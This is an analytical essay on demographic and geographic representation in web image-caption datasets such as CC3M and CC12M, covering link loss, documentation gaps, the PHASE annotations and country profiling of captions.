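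The domain counts don't support that conclusion. If 40,000 websites contributed 11 pairs each and another 60,000 contributed one each, together they would supply 500,000 pairs. One more website could supply the remaining 11.9 million, or 96% of CC12M, and both published figures would still be correct. The real corpus surely looks nothing like this. Changpinyo and colleagues saw the whole distribution and described it as diverse, with a long tail of small contributors. But they didn't publish the share of pairs that came from the largest sites, which readers would need to judge concentration.

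A dataset's domain count can mislead because the images may be spread very unevenly among the domains. The images in *OmniCorpus* (2024), a collection of web pages with their pictures that is larger than CC3M, come from 14 million domains. The average domain has 615 images and the median has six, so a small minority of domains must hold most of the images. Blogspot and WordPress alone account for more than 10%.

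A dataset concentrated on a few domains can still include many different people. Blogspot hosts a huge number of bloggers, so counting it as one source understates how many people contributed. Counting domains can also overstate variety, since a hundred thousand wedding photographers in American suburbs would have a hundred thousand domains and photograph much the same kind of event. All the domains in CC12M also passed a filter for English text, so the count doesn't cover people who publish only in Swahili or Bengali.

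Particular sites may have distorted CC12M. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) found in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* that its captions mention Iceland more often than any other country, and they suggest repeated domains or clusters of similar content as possible reasons. Grouping the Iceland captions by domain would test that.

The check on sensitive words can detect that captions use different words alongside women and men, but only if the captions mention them. Web authors rarely write that someone in a photograph is white, so someone has to look at the images to find out whether a corpus shows mostly white people.

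### Half the links may be dead

CC3M's images get harder to obtain every year. Google released the dataset as a list of web addresses, so anyone who wants the images has to download them from the original servers, and many are no longer there. In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023) obtained 13,501 of the 15,840 validation images (85%) for PHASE, a set of human annotations of the people in CC3M.

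Later downloads recovered fewer pairs. *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?* (October 2026) reports 1,666,040 pairs from CC3M and 7,277,079 from CC12M. It attributes the shortfall to dead links and describes these versions as having "slightly fewer samples" than the originals, but the CC3M figure is half of the original training set. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) avoids much of the loss by using copies of both datasets downloaded in 2021.

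| Training pairs from | Download | Pairs obtained | Share of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M, *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* | 2021 | 2.9 million | 87% |
| CC3M, *DialogCC* | March 2023 | 2,783,547 | 84% |
| CC3M, Garcia and colleagues | 2023 or earlier | 2,099,769 | 63% |
| CC3M, *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?* | 2026 or earlier | 1,666,040 | 50% |
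| CC12M, *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* | 2021 | 10.9 million | 88% |
| CC12M, *LiT* | 2021 or earlier | 10 million | 80% |
| CC12M, *Quality Not Quantity* | 2022 or earlier | 9,594,338 | 77% |
| CC12M, *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?* | 2026 or earlier | 7,277,079 | 59% |

The general direction is clear, but dead links can't fully explain the missing images. Garcia and colleagues obtained 85% of the validation images but only 63% of the training images. If Google split the corpus at random, the two sets should decay at about the same rate. *DialogCC* obtained 84% of the training images at around the same time, so many of the images that Garcia and colleagues lacked were probably still online. The team may have stopped downloading early, or some servers may have refused their requests. The 50% figure could be too low for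 similar reasons.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, looked up every domain in several datasets in 2022. Only 1.04% of CC3M's images, and 1.19% of CC12M's, were on domains that had expired. *DialogCC*'s download in March 2023 missed 16% of CC3M's training images, so most of the missing images were probably on websites that still existed. The sites' owners may have deleted or moved the pictures, or blocked automatic downloads. *Public Domain 12M* (2024), which presents a dataset that stores its own copies of images to avoid this problem, notes that more websites are restricting crawlers and that Flickr has limited access to some of its pictures.

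An address that still works can also return a different image from the one Google collected. A dataset can help users detect this by including a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if the file does. Carlini and colleagues found no hashes in CC3M or CC12M.

### Whose pictures disappear?

If images disappeared at random, the remaining half of CC3M would still show roughly the same mix of people and places as the whole. We don't know whether they did, because no comparison of loss rates across CC3M's sources has been published. Uneven losses could change the mix substantially. Suppose picture agencies supplied 30% of the corpus and 90% of their images can still be downloaded. If half of all the images survive, only about a third of those from other sources do, and the agencies' share has risen from 30% to 54%.

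The opposite is also possible, because agencies have a commercial reason to block mass downloads, while an abandoned personal blog may stay online for decades on a free platform. A researcher could check by requesting every address in CC3M and comparing the success rates by domain. They would need to repeat the test from several networks, because a server that blocks one downloader may accept another.

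The rate of link loss varies between corpora. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports that 76% of 372 million DataComp addresses still worked in a recent crawl.

Because of these losses, any audit of CC3M's pictures, including PHASE, covers only the images that the auditors could download. Models trained in 2019 learned from a fuller set.

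### What the documentation leaves blank

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a partial remedy, a standard set of questions for dataset creators about why and how they collected the data, what it contains and who might be missing. CC3M seems to have no datasheet. CommonPool, the 12.8 billion image-text pairs from the web used in DataComp, has one. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), CommonPool's creators warn in the datasheet that the dataset very probably contains sensitive data. The warning is useful to someone worried about privacy, but it doesn't identify the people in the pictures or those left out.

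Nayeem and Rafiei audited the documentation of 16 datasets in 2026, including CC12M but not CC3M. Two reviewers scored each dataset on six criteria, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a mention and 2 for something a user can inspect, such as a metadata field. Only six of the 16 datasets (37.5%) at least mentioned source or geographic metadata, but those six included all five image-text collections in the audit, each of which scored 2. Ten of the 11 text benchmarks scored 0.

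The reviewers gave CC12M a 2 because its image addresses let a user inspect the sources. This was the only one of the 96 scores on which they disagreed, and they settled on the higher mark. CC3M would presumably get a 2 too, since its files have an address for every image. The Saltcoats row shows that this score is generous. An address gives a user a place to start looking, but in many cases it won't lead to a country or a photographer.

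CC12M also scored 2 for documenting who produced its content, since its paper identifies the text as alt text from web pages, and naming the type of source was enough for the audit. But on CC12M's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets and models, the answer to "Who are the source language producers?" is "Not specified", because that question is about people.

Three further sections of that page, on social impact, biases and other limitations, contain only the placeholder "More Information Needed". Google may not be to blame, as the page credits an outside contributor with adding the dataset. Changpinyo and colleagues do discuss bias in their paper, but someone who downloads CC12M from Hugging Face could easily never see that discussion.

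### Would disclosure laws help?

Despite its gaps, CC3M is far more open than the data behind most commercial models. Hong and colleagues write that companies often don't disclose what they trained on. They couldn't establish whether any popular commercial model had used CommonPool, though some people who reported problems with CommonPool's download software said they were downloading the dataset for a company.

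Two laws now require developers to disclose more about their training data. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the template that the European Commission released in July 2025, companies list the top 10% of the domains they scraped themselves, ranked by the amount of content taken, and small companies give a shorter list. Under the Act as adopted, the duty to publish a summary has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to provide a high-level summary of their training datasets, but not a list of websites. The summary must include the datasets' sources or owners and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material.

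The European list would be the more useful of the two for studying representation. For a corpus with 100,000 domains, it would include about 10,000. Researchers could sort these into agencies, shops, newspapers and blogs, and look up where their owners are based. But the ranking favours large sites. A Tanzanian food blog that contributed 12 photographs would almost certainly fall below the cutoff, and nobody outside the company could tell whether it had trained the model on them.

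Neither law would show who is missing from the pictures. Getty Images would probably appear near the top of many lists, but a reader couldn't tell from the name how many of its photographs come from Saltcoats and how many from the shore of Lake Victoria.

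## Who appears in CC3M: the PHASE annotations

Garcia and colleagues paid people to look at photographs from CC3M and record who appears in them. The resulting annotations, called PHASE, describe 35,347 people in 18,889 images and are the main count of people in the corpus.

### How PHASE was made

Garcia and colleagues first ran YOLOv5, a program that finds objects in images and draws a box around each one. They kept a box if the program labelled it "person" with a confidence above 0.35 and it covered more than 5,000 pixels, or about 70 by 70. They took all the validation images in which YOLOv5 had found someone and a random selection of the training images in which it had. They then checked the boxes by hand and discarded those that held no person or several people, or that came from something other than a photograph. About a sixth of the images failed this check.

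This procedure favours people who are large in the frame and stand apart from others, so PHASE will miss most of the faces in a crowd. The detector is also slightly biased towards lighter-skinned people. In a test on the hand-annotated MS-COCO (COCO) images, it found 55% of them and 49% of darker-skinned people. Garcia and colleagues consider this difference too small to explain their results, and they seem to be right. If the same rates held in CC3M, correcting for them would raise the share of darker-skinned people among those with a skin-tone label from 16.5% to about 18%. The size limit may remove a few more darker-skinned people, because the boxes around them are smaller on average.

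Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then labelled each person in three rounds, with three workers per person in each round. In the first round, they labelled age and gender, choosing "man", "woman" or "unsure" for gender. In the second, they labelled ethnicity and chose one of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from lightest to darkest. In both rounds, they saw only the cut-out person, so that the surroundings wouldn't influence them. In the third, they saw the whole picture and chose an emotion and an activity. A person received a label if at least two of the three workers chose it.

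### How often the workers agreed

Agreement varied a great deal between attributes. The table gives the share of people in the training images on whom all three workers agreed, along with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement between pairs of workers and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If workers agreed 75% of the time and chance alone would give 50%, kappa would be 0.5.

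| Attribute | All three agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 92.5% | 0.89 |
| Activity | 61.8% | 0.65 |
| Skin tone, lighter or darker | 80.0% | 0.59 |
| Age | 48.8% | 0.44 |
| Ethnicity | 50.9% | 0.41 |
| Emotion | 46.5% | 0.37 |
| Skin tone, six types | 27.1% | 0.24 |

The workers agreed so rarely on the six skin types that Garcia and colleagues mostly use two groups, lighter (types 1 to 3) and darker (types 4 to 6).

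Annotators can agree on a label and still be wrong, because people with similar backgrounds can share the same mistaken impression. Of the 84 annotators, 73.8% were from the United States and 20.2% from India. Men made up 57.1%, and only 14.3% of annotators reported having skin types 4 to 6. Garcia and colleagues suggest that these similar backgrounds may be why agreement on ethnicity was as high as it was.

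### Mostly men, mostly White

The workers labelled 63.6% of the people as men and 35.1% as women. They labelled 79.7% as having lighter skin and 15.7% as having darker skin. For ethnicity, the supplement by Garcia and colleagues gives both the individual votes and the final labels, and the two differ.

| Perceived ethnicity | Share of votes | Share of people, by majority |
|---|---|---|
| White | 59.8% | 62.5% |
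| Black | 10.7% | 10.4% |
| Latino | 8.3% | 3.7% |
| Middle Eastern | 5.2% | 1.1% |
| Indian | 4.2% | 2.8% |
| East Asian | 3.7% | 2.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Unsure | 5.3% | 3.6% |
| Other, or no majority | 0.2% | 12.6% |

The method of counting affects the figures for the smallest groups much more than it affects the White majority. Workers cast 5,513 votes for "Middle Eastern", but at least two of them agreed on that label for only 373 people. The 1.1% in the last column therefore reflects both the scarcity of people from the Middle East in the corpus and the workers' difficulty in recognising them. Even the more generous count gives only 4.2% for "Indian", although India alone has more than a sixth of the world's population.

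PHASE also has fewer Black women than the separate gaps in gender and ethnicity would produce. It has 13,651 people labelled both man and White, and 823 labelled both woman and Black. Women make up 35.1% of all the people, and 3,664 people are labelled Black, so we would expect about 1,290 Black women if gender and ethnicity were unrelated in CC3M. The actual count of 823 is 36% lower.

### Sport accounts for half the gender gap

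Men and women also appear doing different things. Workers labelled 42.8% of the women as posing, compared with 21% of the men. For sports the figures are 5.1% and 26.9%.

Multiplying these shares by the number of men and women gives about 6,050 men and 630 women playing sport. PHASE has roughly 10,100 more men than women, so sport accounts for more than half of the difference. Men make up 58% of the people not playing sport. News coverage of professional sport is mostly of men, and newspapers and picture agencies photograph it constantly. This probably matters much more here than the small global gap between men's and women's internet access, but PHASE doesn't record where the pictures came from, so this is an inference.

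The workers also labelled women as happy more often than men, and as neutral less often. These labels are weaker evidence of what the pictures show, because the workers often disagreed about emotions and may have applied gender stereotypes themselves.

*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025), which shares three of PHASE's four authors, measured how closely gender is tied to the rest of the picture. The team balanced the numbers of men and women, then trained a program to guess a person's gender from a list of the objects in the image. The program was right 81.3% of the time on PHASE and between 70.6% and 76.3% on three other datasets, including COCO, compared with 50% by chance. A program that saw only the colours of a PHASE image, shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, was right 68% of the time. Adding more pictures of women posing wouldn't remove these skewed associations.

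### An odd difference between the two samples

The validation and training images in PHASE seem to differ too much to be random samples of the same corpus. YOLOv5 found people in 42% of the validation images that Garcia and colleagues had downloaded, but in only 24% of the training images. The mix of people differs too. According to the published tables, at most 64% of the annotated validation images contain a man, while at least 74% of the training images must contain one for the total across both sets to be right.

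If Google split CC3M at random, such large differences shouldn't occur. Google later removed some examples from the validation set, and more than a third of the training images were unavailable when Garcia and colleagues tried to download them, so either set may have changed. The exact percentages could shift with a better sample. White people would probably still be a large majority, but the ratio of men to women is less certain.

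### Is CC3M more unbalanced than COCO?

Garcia and colleagues conclude that CC3M is more unbalanced than COCO in both gender and skin tone, and they take this as a sign that automatic collection makes the problem worse. Their COCO figures come from *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky, 2021), for which workers labeled 28,315 people in much the same way.

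| | CC3M | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 63.6% | 47.4% |
| Women | 35.1% | 23.7% |
| No gender label | 1% | 29% |
| Gap between men and women | 28.5 points | 23.7 points |
| Men per woman | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Lighter skin | 79.7% | 61.0% |
| Darker skin | 15.7% | 8.1% |
| No skin-tone label | 5% | 31% |
| Gap between lighter and darker | 64.0 points | 52.9 points |
| Lighter-skinned people per darker-skinned person | 5.1 | 7.5 |

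The claim is true for the gaps in percentage points, but COCO is the more unbalanced of the two when measured by ratios.

The measures disagree because nearly a third of the people in COCO have no label. Comparing the gaps in percentage points amounts to assuming that these people are evenly split between the two groups, while comparing ratios amounts to assuming that they have the same mix as the labelled people. If we leave out unlabelled people, the gender gap is 29 points in CC3M and 33 in COCO, and the skin-tone gap is 67 points in CC3M and 77 in COCO.

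The ratio is more believable for skin tone. An even split among COCO's unlabelled people would mean that half of them have darker skin, but only 12% of the labelled people do. Gender is harder to judge. If COCO's unlabelled people were half men and half women, its ratio would drop to 1.6 men per woman, below CC3M's 1.8.

Zhao and colleagues told workers to choose "unsure" when a person was too small or unclear. In PHASE, the manual check had already removed many difficult boxes, and press and stock photographs presumably show faces more clearly than the everyday scenes in COCO. PHASE and COCO therefore differ both in who appears and in how easy those people are to label.

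A count based on captions gives yet another answer. *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models* (Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues, 2023) classifies images as male, female or neutral by the gendered words in their captions, leaving out images whose captions mention both men and women. By this measure CC3M's validation set is roughly balanced, with 901 male images, 945 female and 1,095 neutral. A COCO validation set has about twice as many male images as female, 725 to 363.

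CC3M's captions are a poor guide to gender, though, because Google's software replaced many people's names with "person" or "actor", and Cabello and colleagues deliberately didn't count "actor" as male. If many of the men were named athletes, they would have ended up in the neutral group. PHASE's own validation images fall in between, with 1,950 showing only men and 1,617 showing only women, a ratio of 1.2 to 1. The claim that CC3M is worse than COCO is therefore hard to defend. Both show far more light-skinned than dark-skinned people, and COCO did no better even though human annotators captioned it with care.

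### Captioning models trained on CC3M

Garcia and colleagues also used PHASE to test several models. Only the two captioning models, OFA and ClipCap, were trained on CC3M, so tests of the other models can't show how the corpus affects a model.

For captioning, they hid words such as "woman" and "his" in the models' captions and trained a classifier to guess the gender of the person in the picture from the remaining words. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier was right 74.7% of the time with OFA's captions and 76.7% with ClipCap's. They repeated the test with the original web captions and used the difference in accuracy to measure how much each model had amplified the bias. The difference was only 2.0 percentage points for OFA and 2.7 for ClipCap, so nearly all the clues were already in the web captions.

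A caption can contain a clue to gender and still be accurate. If far more men than women appear playing football, accurate captions will mention football more often for men. But the two models also got the person's gender wrong in 4.3% and 7.9% of captions.

Garcia and colleagues report that both models amplify bias for every attribute, except OFA for skin tone. Age has the clearest effect, at 7.9 and 6.2 points. When the team retrained the classifier, the gender scores had a standard deviation of 1.8 to 3.7 points, about as large as the reported amplification. The ethnicity groups had only 64 samples each, and the team says it can't draw reliable conclusions about them.

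### Why the largest groups did worst with CLIP

In the CLIP test, the model had to find the right caption for each image among all 4,614 captions in the annotated validation set. The table shows how often the right caption was among its top ten choices. For the last column, Garcia and colleagues covered the people in the images with black boxes.

| Group | Images | Right caption in top ten | With people blacked out |
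|---|---|---|---|
| Babies and children | 350 | 74.0% | 29.1% |
| Young adults | 1,349 | 60.9% | 21.9% |
| Adults | 1,509 | 55.9% | 25.6% |
| Seniors | 128 | 71.1% | 34.4% |
| Men | 1,950 | 63.1% | 30.6% |
| Women | 1,617 | 59.1% | 20.0% |
| Lighter skin | 3,166 | 59.9% | 22.9% |
| Darker skin | 318 | 62.3% | 29.6% |

CLIP did better on darker-skinned people than on lighter-skinned people, although PHASE has ten times as many images of the latter. It also did worst on adults, the largest age group. Garcia and colleagues conclude that the number of samples is not the only source of the differences.

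That is surely true, but this test is weak evidence about the value of more training examples. The table counts test images, and OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million other pairs, so the counts don't show how many people of each kind CLIP saw in training. A large group may even be at a disadvantage in such a test, because CLIP has more near-identical captions to choose from. A caption like "actor attends the premiere" fits a great many photographs of adults, while a caption about a baby has fewer similar captions it could be confused with.

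The difference in CLIP's scores between skin tones may also be due to chance. When Garcia and colleagues repeatedly drew 318 lighter-skinned images at random, CLIP scored 60.1% on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The 62.3% for darker skin is within one standard deviation of that average. They suggest that captions mention skin colour more often when it is dark, which would make those captions easier to match. In COCO, Zhao and colleagues found racial terms in 0.54% of descriptions of people who appeared Black and 0.03% of descriptions of people who appeared white. But if CC3M's captions are similar, these terms are too rare to account for a difference of two points.

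The gender difference is better supported, and it grew from 4 points to almost 11 when black boxes covered the people. CLIP must have been matching captions to the surroundings, and a stadium is easier to match than a plain studio background. Hirota and colleagues found a related problem with using PHASE to measure bias. They tested how unevenly CLIP models pick men and women for phrases such as "a photo of a doctor". Blurring the backgrounds changed one model's bias score by 43% to 51%, even though the people stayed the same.

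### What Stable Diffusion drew

Garcia and colleagues also gave the 4,614 captions to Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, and labelled 100 of the results by hand. For captions with neutral words such as "person", 47.4% of the generated people were men and 35.5% were women, while 54.0% had lighter skin and 26.6% had darker skin. The ratio of lighter to darker skin was two to one, compared with five to one in CC3M's photographs. A hundred images is a small sample, and Stable Diffusion was trained on other data, mainly images from LAION.

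The model's safety checker, which is meant to catch pornographic or violent images, seemed to flag women more often. Women appeared alone in 35.0% of the original photographs but accounted for 51.6% of the flagged results. The paper reports 36 flagged images, but the percentages in its supplement only fit a total of 31, of which 16 came from photographs of women. If gender made no difference, we would expect about 11. The five extra images suggest that it did, but they could be due to chance.

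### Too few images for a bias test

Ross, Katz and Barbu (2020) came across CC3M's gaps by accident three years before PHASE. In *Measuring Social Biases in Grounded Vision and Language Embeddings*, they wanted to test whether models associate some groups more strongly with certain ideas, for example men with careers and women with family. Each test needs equal numbers of pictures for every combination, such as men at work, women at work, men with family and women with family.

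Ross and colleagues planned 13 tests but could assemble only two from CC3M, both about gender. The test on career and family had 203 images, and the one on occupations had 171. They couldn't build any of the tests that compare Black and white Americans. They could assemble only the same two tests from COCO, and eventually collected images for all 13 from Google Images.

Ross and colleagues blame a lack of diversity in the two datasets. PHASE suggests a more complicated explanation for CC3M. If its proportions hold for the rest of the training images, CC3M has tens of thousands of photographs of people whom annotators would label as Black. A test needs specific kinds of photographs, such as those of Black women working in science, and these may be scarce. But they would also be very hard to find by searching the captions, which rarely give a person's race and no longer contain names.

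Ross and colleagues ran the two tests that they could run on ViLBERT, a model trained on CC3M. It associated men more strongly with careers and stereotypically male occupations, with differences of about 0.7 to 1.4 standard deviations. Pictures that contradicted the stereotype didn't reduce these differences. CC3M may not be the source of these associations, because the language half of ViLBERT started out as BERT, which had already learned from books and Wikipedia. Such scores also don't predict unfair results in use, since Cabello and colleagues found that a model's internal associations were independent of its accuracy gaps between groups.

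### The limits of judging by appearance

The workers labeled the people in the photographs by appearance, without consulting them. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), an audit of a larger corpus, warns that such labels can misgender people, and PHASE has no option for anyone who is neither a man nor a woman. In *FACET* (2023), another set of annotations, annotators judge "perceived gender presentation" and can choose an answer outside the two categories.

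*FACET* also avoids the Fitzpatrick scale, which PHASE uses, because earlier research found it unreliable for labelling images. Dermatologists developed the scale to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, and its two darkest types were added later. In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) had professional photographers rate people's skin on a newer ten-tone scale. For one person, photographers in India mostly chose tones 3 to 5, while those in the United States chose 5 to 7. Ratings from larger groups of annotators in five countries also differed by region. PHASE's workers may also have judged skin tone differently by region, since about 17 were from India but only 12 of all 84 put their own skin in the three darker types.

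Schumann and colleagues recommend ten annotators per image, two from each of five regions, when the lighting is poor or unknown. PHASE used three per image, and most of its annotators were American. A more varied group might reclassify some people's skin as lighter or darker, but it would have to reclassify a very large number of people to close the 64-point gap.

The annotators' own race or skin colour seems to matter less than their region. Zhao and colleagues found that pairs of workers of different races disagreed about skin tone no more than pairs of the same race. *Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023) found no significant effect of annotators' own skin tone among 165 participants, but agreement changed with the order in which the tones appeared on screen and with the type of image, including whether it showed a face.

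Ethnicity is the least reliable of the demographic labels. PHASE takes its categories from FairFace, a dataset of labelled faces. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) trained one classifier on each of four such datasets, including FairFace, and compared how they labelled people from eight ethnic groups. The classifiers agreed almost perfectly on Koreans (a kappa of 0.96) and Icelanders (0.94), and well on Gambians (0.89). They agreed much less on Ethiopians (0.58), Filipinos (0.47) and the Baloch of western South Asia (0.35). Khan and Fu conclude that the categories partly encode stereotypes and leave out people who don't fit them. A similar problem may explain why many votes for "Middle Eastern" in PHASE never became a majority.

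Such labels, which record a stranger's impression, are still useful for studying discrimination, because people suffer discrimination based on the race that others believe them to be. They are much less useful for finding out whether a corpus includes people from places with little internet access. A worker who labels a woman as Black can't tell from a cropped photograph whether she lives in London or on the shore of Lake Victoria.

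## Which countries the captions name

Captions sometimes name the town or country where a picture was taken, which PHASE's cropped photographs don't show. Geographic profiling uses these names to estimate which countries appear in a dataset's images.

Researchers first tried to locate the pictures in older datasets made for image classification. In *No Classification without Representation* (2017), Shankar, Halpern and colleagues used web addresses and surrounding text to find the country for about 2 million of the 9 million images in Google's Open Images. More than 32% of the located images were from the United States, and six countries in North America and Europe accounted for 60%, compared with 1% for China and 2% for India. In ImageNet, another of these datasets, the American share was about 45%. Shankar and colleagues also asked people in Hyderabad to find wedding pictures from their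 own communities online, and a classifier trained on ImageNet often labelled the grooms "chain mail".

*Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) profiles three image-caption corpora: the English part of Re-LAION, DataComp-1B and CC12M. The data for the third are from CC12M, although the abstract calls it "Conceptual Captions" and the reference list cites the 2018 paper on CC3M. The method wouldn't work on CC3M, because Google's software deleted the place names from its captions or replaced them with general words. CC12M is the dataset most closely related to CC3M that the method can be used on.

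### From a caption to a country

Basu and colleagues chose 20 common things, including houses, kitchens, roads, beaches, flags and wedding dresses. For each one they drew up to a million captions per corpus that contained the word. One of their examples for "bedroom" is "Four Bedroom House In Ntinda For Rent". The method handles it in four steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, picks out the place name, "Ntinda".
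2. A program looks up the ten most similar names in GeoNames, a public database of places, along with their countries.
3. Gemini reads the caption again with this list and names a country. Ntinda is a suburb of Kampala, so the right answer is Uganda.
4. An image classifier checks that the picture shows a bedroom. If it shows only the front of the house, the pair drops out of the bedroom count.

Basu and colleagues tested the first three steps on captions whose countries they knew. The table compares the method with a simple search for place names. Precision is the share of the method's country labels that are correct. Among captions that have a country, recall is the share the method labels correctly.

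| Test captions | Simple search: precision / recall | Gemini with GeoNames: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 captions from LAION | 90% / 28% | 91% / 93% |
| About 57,000 captions with place names inserted from GeoNames | 24% / 80% | 97% / 91% |
| 1,665 Wikipedia sentences about ten countries with low GDP | 13% / 81% | 95% / 91% |

The middle row slightly overstates how well the method works, because GeoNames supplied both the test names and the lookup. The ten countries in the last row include Malta and Uruguay, which are small but not poor. Still, the method is clearly much better than searching for names.

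The country labels had a precision of 91% on real web captions, so about 9 in 100 are wrong. That error rate is more than twice Africa's entire share of the labels, so the figures for rarely mentioned countries are rough. The image classifier also makes mistakes, scoring 0.88 on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 0.69 for CLIP without extra training.

### Captions that name no country

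More than half of the captions name no place that Gemini could assign to a country: 55.1% in Re-LAION, 57.6% in DataComp-1B and 58.0% in CC12M. The share depends heavily on the subject. In Re-LAION, it is 17% for hotels, whose owners want guests to find them, and 83% for kitchens. The results therefore cover hotels much better than the insides of people's homes.

Looking at the pictures instead doesn't solve this problem. Basu and colleagues tried GeoCLIP, a 2023 model that predicts where a photograph was taken. It got the country right for 60% of photos of hills but only 20% of photos of kitchens.

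Gemini also had to answer "no" when a caption named only a continent or a loose region such as the Caribbean. "Woman selling fish at an African market" would therefore count as having no location. Changpinyo and colleagues had listed "africa" among the place names that can be very frequent in CC12M. If web authors write "African" for pictures from Africa but "French" or "Italian" for pictures from Europe, the method undercounts Africa more than Europe, though nobody has measured by how much.

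### Three countries with half the captions

The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada account for 48.0% of the captions that name a country, averaged over the three corpora. About one in eighteen of the world's people live in those three countries. In Re-LAION, 15 countries account for 77.2% of the captions that name a country. Twelve countries rank in the top 15 in all three corpora.

| Continent | Re-LAION, English | DataComp-1B | CC12M | Re-LAION, Spanish | Re-LAION, Hindi |
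|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 42.8% | 33.6% | 36.9% | 18.0% | 2.8% |
| Europe | 30.8% | 39.2% | 28.6% | 40.9% | 3.0% |
| Asia | 16.7% | 17.4% | 22.0% | 11.0% | 92.6% |
| Oceania | 4.4% | 4.3% | 6.8% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Africa | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| South America | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 26.4% | 0.2% |

Across the three English collections, Africa averages 3.8% and South America 1.8%. South America has the smallest share, but Africa is more underrepresented relative to its population, since nearly a fifth of all people live in Africa and about a twentieth in South America. Asia, with almost 60% of the world's people, is about as underrepresented as South America.

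The shares also vary by subject. Africa has 6.4% of the located flags in Re-LAION but only 1.3% of the lakes. Flags are an unusual case because the method counts "Wooden Framed HOME American Flag" towards the United States wherever the photo was taken. None of the 20 subjects is a person, an animal or a news event, so if English-speaking authors mostly publish pictures of African wildlife or of disasters, those pictures would hardly affect these figures.

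Which places the captions name depends heavily on their language. In Re-LAION's Spanish captions, South America's share is 16 times as high as in the English ones. Nayeem and Rafiei found a similar shift in captions from Wikipedia, where the US share of located captions was 20.0% in English and 8.5% in a balanced mix of French, German, Spanish and Japanese. So a corpus that accepts only English leaves out many pictures of South America that people have already put online and described in other languages.

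Africa doesn't gain in the same way. Its share is 3.8% in Greek and 1.7% in Japanese, and it is lower in Spanish and Hindi than in English. But none of these four languages is widely spoken in Africa. Basu and colleagues didn't test Arabic, French, Portuguese or Swahili, which might have raised Africa's share.

### How many pictures should a country have?

A country's share of the captions shouldn't always match its share of the population. A landlocked country, for example, should appear in few captions about beaches. For eight of their subjects, Basu and colleagues therefore compared each country's share of the captions with an estimate of its share of the subject in the real world. They called a country underrepresented if its caption share was less than two-thirds of that estimate, and overrepresented if it was at least 1.5 times the estimate.

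On average, 33.8% of countries were underrepresented in Re-LAION and 32.4% were overrepresented. The United States was consistently overrepresented, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were often underrepresented.

The averages aren't very useful, because some of the standards behind them are poor. For mountains, the comparison uses each country's average elevation. Bhutan's is about four times that of the United States, so by this standard a good corpus would have four times as many pictures of Bhutanese mountains as of American ones. For jewellery, it uses exports, and 70.8% of countries come out as overrepresented, probably because a few countries export most of the world's jewellery. For houses, it uses the number of households, which is much more sensible. By that standard, 47.5% of countries were underrepresented and 14.5% overrepresented.

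### More pictures, but not always more variety

A country could have thousands of pictures that all look alike. To check for this, Basu and colleagues calculated a Vendi score for each country and subject with more than 100 images. The score estimates how many really different images a set contains:

$$\text{div}(S) = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

$N$ is the number of images, and the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of a table whose entries are the similarities between every pair of images, each divided by $N$. A hundred copies of one photograph score 1. Fifty copies each of two completely unrelated photographs score 2, and a hundred unrelated photographs score 100.

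Countries with more images tended to have more varied ones, but the link was moderate, with an average rank correlation of 0.54 in Re-LAION and 0.67 in DataComp-1B. In Re-LAION, Norway has 715 road pictures and a variety score of 8.8, while Mexico has 274 and a score of 14.0. The Norwegian pictures are mostly of roads through mountain scenery, while the captions of the Mexican ones also mention police and migrants. A high score can therefore come from pictures of trouble on the road as well as from a better selection of roads.

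Basu and colleagues then tested a model trained on such data: Stable Diffusion v1.3, a 2022 image generator trained on LAION's English captions. They generated 250 images for each subject and country with prompts like "photo of a kitchen in Morocco". They measured realism as the share of generated images that closely resemble real ones from the corpus, and coverage as the share of real images that closely resemble a generated one. The generated images were plausible but varied little, with moderate to high realism and coverage close to zero.

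This happened on every continent, including North America, so a shortage of training pictures can't be the whole explanation. The subset of Re-LAION that Basu and colleagues studied has 30,818 American kitchens and 144 Moroccan ones, yet the generated American kitchens were less varied, scoring 1.7 against 2.5 for the Moroccan ones. Part of the Moroccan variety was error, as some of the images had no kitchen in them. Repeating one short prompt 250 times also tends to produce similar images, whereas the real pictures came with many different captions. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that this may account for some of the gap in variety between real and generated pictures.

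The generated images of Indian cars are more worrying. They show old, dilapidated cars, although the real pictures in the corpus show a wide range, so adding more pictures of India might not fix the problem.

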